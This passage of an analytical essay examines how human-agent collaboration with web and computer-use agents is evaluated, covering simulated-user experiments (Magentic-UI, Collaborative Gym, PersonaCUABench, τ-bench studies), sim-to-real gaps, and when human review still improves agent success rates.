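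| Of those, families who hadn't noticed | 15 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Parent's active time per errand | 1 min | 8 min | 11 min | 2 min |
| Requests per errand | 0 | – | 12 | 2 |
| Parent's share of steps | 0% | 100% | 25% | 5% |

System A has the highest success rate and the fewest wrong purchases. But parents spend three minutes longer per errand with it than they would buying the tickets themselves, which comes to 75 extra minutes for each of the four additional successes. The 25% share of steps does not reflect this extra time, because reading and answering twelve requests adds no steps. System B has one fewer success than parents alone but saves them six minutes per errand.

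B also gains more per request. Compared with the agent alone, A gains 26 successes from 1,200 requests, or one for every 46, while B gains 21 from 200, or about one for every ten. Most families would probably prefer B, though one that had travelled a long way for the visit might reasonably choose A.

### Three baselines

A study of a person and an agent working together needs results for the agent alone, the person alone and the two together. If researchers compared System A only with the agent alone, they would report a 26-point gain but miss that parents could have done nearly as well without it, in less time.

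Few studies compare a person alone, an agent alone, and the two together. CowPilot does, but the pair's lead over a person working alone was fewer than two tasks, and the study didn't measure time. The experiment on intermediate checks found a time saving of about 14%, but it compared two checking schedules and had no condition in which people did the work themselves.

Pairing a person with an agent doesn't always improve performance. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which teams of people and AI did worse on average than people or AI alone. A fair test compares the pair with whichever member does better alone, since someone who knows that the agent is more reliable can let it do the task.

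### Magentic-UI's simulated users

Mozannar and colleagues used a language model as a simulated user to test how much a person might add to Magentic-UI on 162 GAIA questions. The simulated user commented on the plan, answered if the agent got stuck and asked for help, and gave its own answer if the agent finished without one. It had no tools, so it couldn't browse.

The agents ran on GPT-4o. One simulated user ran on o4-mini, a stronger model. The other also ran on GPT-4o but had side information about each question, including a human-written plan for solving it.

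| | Questions answered correctly | Tasks in which the agent asked for help | Requests per task, where it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 30.3% | – | – |
| With a user run by a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| With a user holding side information | 51.9% | 10% | 1.1 |

The agent's requests for help can't explain most of these gains. The informed user raised the number of correct answers by 35, from 49 to 84, but the agent asked for help in only about 16 tasks. The stronger model added 20 correct answers, with requests in about seven tasks. The rest of the improvement must have come from comments on the plan, answers the user supplied, or variation between runs, so the rate of requests understates how much the user was involved.

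The informed user supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, or about 29, but Mozannar and colleagues don't report how many of those answers were right. The human-written plans often contained the correct answer. The researchers tuned the user's instructions to stop it from giving answers away, but it still did so in 6% of the tasks in which the agent answered, or about eight. If all the supplied and leaked answers were correct, and the agent would otherwise have failed those tasks, they could account for the whole gain of 35. They probably account for less, but the experiment can't separate the effect of better collaboration from the effect of a user who already had the answer. Having the simulated user answer alone from its notes would have helped to separate the two.

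The result with the stronger model has a similar problem. When Mozannar and colleagues ran Magentic-UI on o4-mini without a user, it scored 42.5% on GAIA's separate test questions. That is close to the 42.6% scored with the more capable user, so replacing the agent's model may have helped as much as adding that user. The comparison is only suggestive because the two sets of questions differ.

Mozannar and colleagues conclude that a person can narrow the gap between an agent and human performance at a fraction of the cost. People score about 92% on GAIA, so the informed user closed roughly a third of the gap. The experiment involved no human time, so the cost is unknown, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't measure productivity. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and o4-mini from 2025, so a helper of this kind would probably add much less to a current agent.

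### Are the gains a lower bound?

Mozannar and colleagues argue that these figures are a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real people can step in at any time with any kind of input, while the simulated user contributes only when the system asks it to.

The premise is true, and a real person can also open the browser and look something up. But the conclusion needs another premise, that a real person would do at least as well as the simulated user at the moments when it did contribute. There are good reasons to doubt this:

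- The simulated user reads every plan and answers every request. Real people skim plans and miss errors, and in one experiment on editing plans they made some sound plans worse.
- The informed user held a worked solution. One GAIA question asks for the check digit that a fungal order's database number would have if it were an ISBN. Hardly anyone who needed to ask that would already have a plan for answering it.
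- Some of the measured gain came from answers the user gave away.

Users sometimes do have privileged information. A parent, for example, knows the children's ages, which no website can supply. But GAIA's questions are about public facts, so the experiment gave the user an unrealistic advantage. The figures are better read as an estimate of what an attentive and unusually well-informed helper could add, and an ordinary user might add more or less.

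### Collaborative Gym

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) tested human-agent pairs with both simulated and real users. The tasks were planning a trip, writing the related-work section of a research paper, and analysing a table of data. The person and the agent shared a workspace, and either could act or send a message without waiting for a turn.

In the simulated version, GPT-4o played the user and held hidden preferences and facts about each task. Pairs had 30 steps to deliver a result. They delivered less often than the agent alone in most cases, but what they delivered tended to be better. These are the figures for travel planning, using the version of the agent that first decides whether to act, send a message or wait:

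| Model | Delivered, alone → pair | Quality of delivered plans (0–1), alone → pair | Quality counting undelivered plans as zero, alone → pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% → 74% | 0.59 → 0.67 | 0.52 → 0.49 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 98% → 85% | 0.62 → 0.70 | 0.60 → 0.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% → 94% | 0.58 → 0.68 | 0.57 → 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% → 71% | 0.65 → 0.71 | 0.48 → 0.50 |

The last column, which isn't in the paper, is the product of the other two measures. By this measure, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained much from having a partner. Quality among delivered plans can also rise simply because the pair failed to finish the harder ones.

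The delivery problem disappeared when 99 real people worked with a GPT-4o agent. All 150 sessions produced a result, because the participants made sure the task got finished. They preferred the joint result to the agent's solo attempt in 86% of travel plans, 74% of data analyses and 66% of related-work sections. They may have favoured work they had helped to produce, and the solo agent had only the opening request to work from. Nobody did the tasks without the agent, so the study doesn't show whether the agent helped the people.

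The simulation was better at predicting what would go wrong. Communication failures occurred in 80% of simulated sessions and 65% of real ones. The frequencies of 26 error types in simulated and real sessions had a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 would mean an identical order.

Shao and colleagues also measured how evenly the partners shared the initiative, meaning who directed the work or established what both sides understood:

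H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log_N(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is partner i's share of the messages that show initiative, and N is the number of partners. H is 1 for an even split and is defined as 0 if one partner shows no initiative. If one of two partners sends nine of every ten such messages, H is about 0.47. H doesn't show which partner sent more, so it can't distinguish an agent that ignores its user from a user who has to spell out every step. In the related-work sessions, which had the lowest balance (0.63) and the lowest satisfaction (3.06 out of 5), users often had to give step-by-step instructions.

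### Interactive benchmarks in 2026

Newer benchmarks make interaction part of the task, though nearly always with simulated users. Each of the 306 tasks in *AppWorld-UL* (2026) requires the agent to clarify a vague goal, report that a goal is impossible, or seek confirmation. However, the agent works through programming interfaces rather than on a screen.

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao et al., 2026) tested browser agents on 74 tasks and varied who was asking. A language model played 44 invented people, such as a retired traveller or a manager with a deadline. It rewrote each original instruction in the words of the person it was playing and answered the agent's questions. The agent never saw the original instruction but was scored against it.

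Across nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, average completion fell from 68.9% of requirements with the original instructions to 44.1% with the rewritten ones. Every model lost at least 28% of its score. Li, Cao and colleagues traced the cause in each of the 1,230 cases where the rewritten request scored lower:

| Main cause | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The agent acted on what the user said but got something wrong | 59.9% |
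| The user never mentioned a requirement | 17.1% |
| The user had asked the agent to stop before the final step | 11.2% |
| The agent stopped early on its own | 9.7% |
| The agent ignored something the user had said | 2.1% |

The third row reflects a fault in the scoring, not in the agents. One simulated user wanted to hire a freelancer and asked for a fixed price before the agent sent anything. The agent stopped before sending the offer, and the user rated it five out of five, but the scoring program recorded a failure. In tasks that required an action and not just information, such stops made up 40% of the cases in which completion fell. An agent that fills the basket and waits for the parent, as instructed, would also be marked as failing.

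Asking more questions didn't recover the loss. When GPT-6 Astra had to ask at least one before acting, completion of the rewritten requests went from 43.4% to 42.1%. In the main experiment, only 24% of the questions that agents chose to ask concerned something the user had left out. On action tasks with the original instructions, requiring a question lowered completion from 58.3% to 47.2%, because the simulated user replied with constraints that weren't in the task. A real person who had already said everything might have answered that there was nothing to add.

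The user's judgment can't safely replace the program's check of whether a task succeeded. Simulated users judged 56% of failed action tasks complete when the agent delivered them, and 27% after seeing what had changed on the site. A satisfaction survey at delivery would therefore miss many of the errors that matter most to a family, such as the wrong date on a ticket.

### Do simulated users predict real ones?

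The best direct evidence comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles requests to an airline or a shop. They kept the agent fixed and compared 451 people playing the customer in 165 tasks with 31 simulated customers.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and scored higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. That 14-point difference is larger than the 12 points Magentic-UI gained from its simulated o4-mini user, although the tasks are too different to subtract one figure from the other. The simulators were more polite than people and offered more details unprompted. About 29% of human messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

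Simulated users can also make an agent look worse than it is. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, had people in four countries try 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Part of the first difference is probably chance, because the researchers sorted tasks by only five simulated runs, and an agent that failed all five through bad luck will tend to do better on the same task with anyone. Chance is a weaker explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%.

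Results also depend on which model simulates the user and which people it simulates. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the simulated user's model, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, the agent's success rate rose from 67.0% to 75.9%. With real people, the agent succeeded for 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulation was also less accurate for the second group.

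A benchmark score therefore depends partly on which model simulates the user. The main *OSWorld 2.0* results used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the simulated user. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports a run in which the same model configuration, qwen3.7-plus, served as agent, user and evaluator. Few of the tasks involve the user, so the effect on the total score is probably small, but an agent may work more easily with a copy of itself than with a person.

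More realistic user simulators may help, though it is hard to tell which ones are realistic. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes user models trained on real conversations, which lowered the apparent performance of assistants. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also found lower success with specialised user models, but they attribute it to the user models' trouble following complex role-play instructions. A lower score therefore doesn't by itself show that a simulator is realistic.

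Tests of the simulators also have gaps. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users, such as dropping the user's constraints or approving broken work. Four existing evaluation methods each detected between none and six of the ten. All four missed a simulated user who favoured one agent over the others, and some overall scores were higher for simulated users told to accept broken work. The researchers' new set of measures detected all ten, but this is less surprising because they also chose the faults. They then compared six simulators on 351 real sessions and found that the one that ranked agents most accurately wasn't the one that behaved most like real users.

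A simulated user can be good enough for comparing two agents and still give a misleading success rate. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend running the broad comparison with simulated users and repeating a smaller set of tasks with people. They warn that their findings may not extend to web tasks, and there doesn't seem to be an equivalent study of browser or computer-use agents.

### Do agents that outscore people still need them?

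The best agents now score well above the human reference of 72.4% on OSWorld-Verified. It is tempting to conclude that people no longer have anything to contribute:

1. The agent completes more benchmark tasks than a person does.
2. The benchmark tasks are like the ones people delegate.
3. Therefore, the agent no longer needs a person.

The conclusion doesn't follow even on the benchmark's own terms, because an agent that beats a person working alone doesn't necessarily beat the pair. Suppose an agent succeeds 86% of the time and a person reviews every result. The person catches 54% of the wrong results and rejects 8% of the right ones, as participants did with the ordinary trace in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. They redo whatever they reject and succeed 72.4% of the time, regardless of why the agent failed. The pair then succeeds about 89.5% of the time, 3.5 percentage points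 more than the agent alone, even though the person is worse at the task than the agent.

With those figures, review stops raising the success rate once the agent reaches about 94%, because the person then spoils as many results as they rescue. The argument is therefore partly right. Routine review does harm above a certain agent success rate, but that rate depends on how well people spot errors and is well above the human score. Review may stop being worth the person's time long before the agent reaches it.

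The second premise is weaker. Benchmark designers specify the whole goal and write a program that checks for success. Many real requests leave out details such as the entry time, the children's ages or which date "next Saturday" means. In PersonaCUABench, the same models scored about a third lower on the same tasks when requests were in a user's own words. Most of that loss arose after the agent had received the relevant information, so more conversation might not have prevented it. But the drop shows that a score on complete instructions is weak evidence of how an agent will handle ordinary ones. Skill at buying tickets also doesn't give an agent permission to spend a family's money.

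Some tasks do fit the benchmark's conditions. Renaming 200 photos by date, or copying the aquarium's opening hours into a calendar, leaves almost nothing to interpret. The user can check the result at a glance or with a program, and can undo any mistakes. A strong agent can reasonably do such work alone, and a person who supervised every step would mostly lose time. A detailed ticket request can come close to meeting these conditions. "Four tickets for Saturday the 12th at 10:00, from the official site, under $150 in total" leaves little open except whether the parent still wants to pay when the agent reaches a non-refundable checkout.
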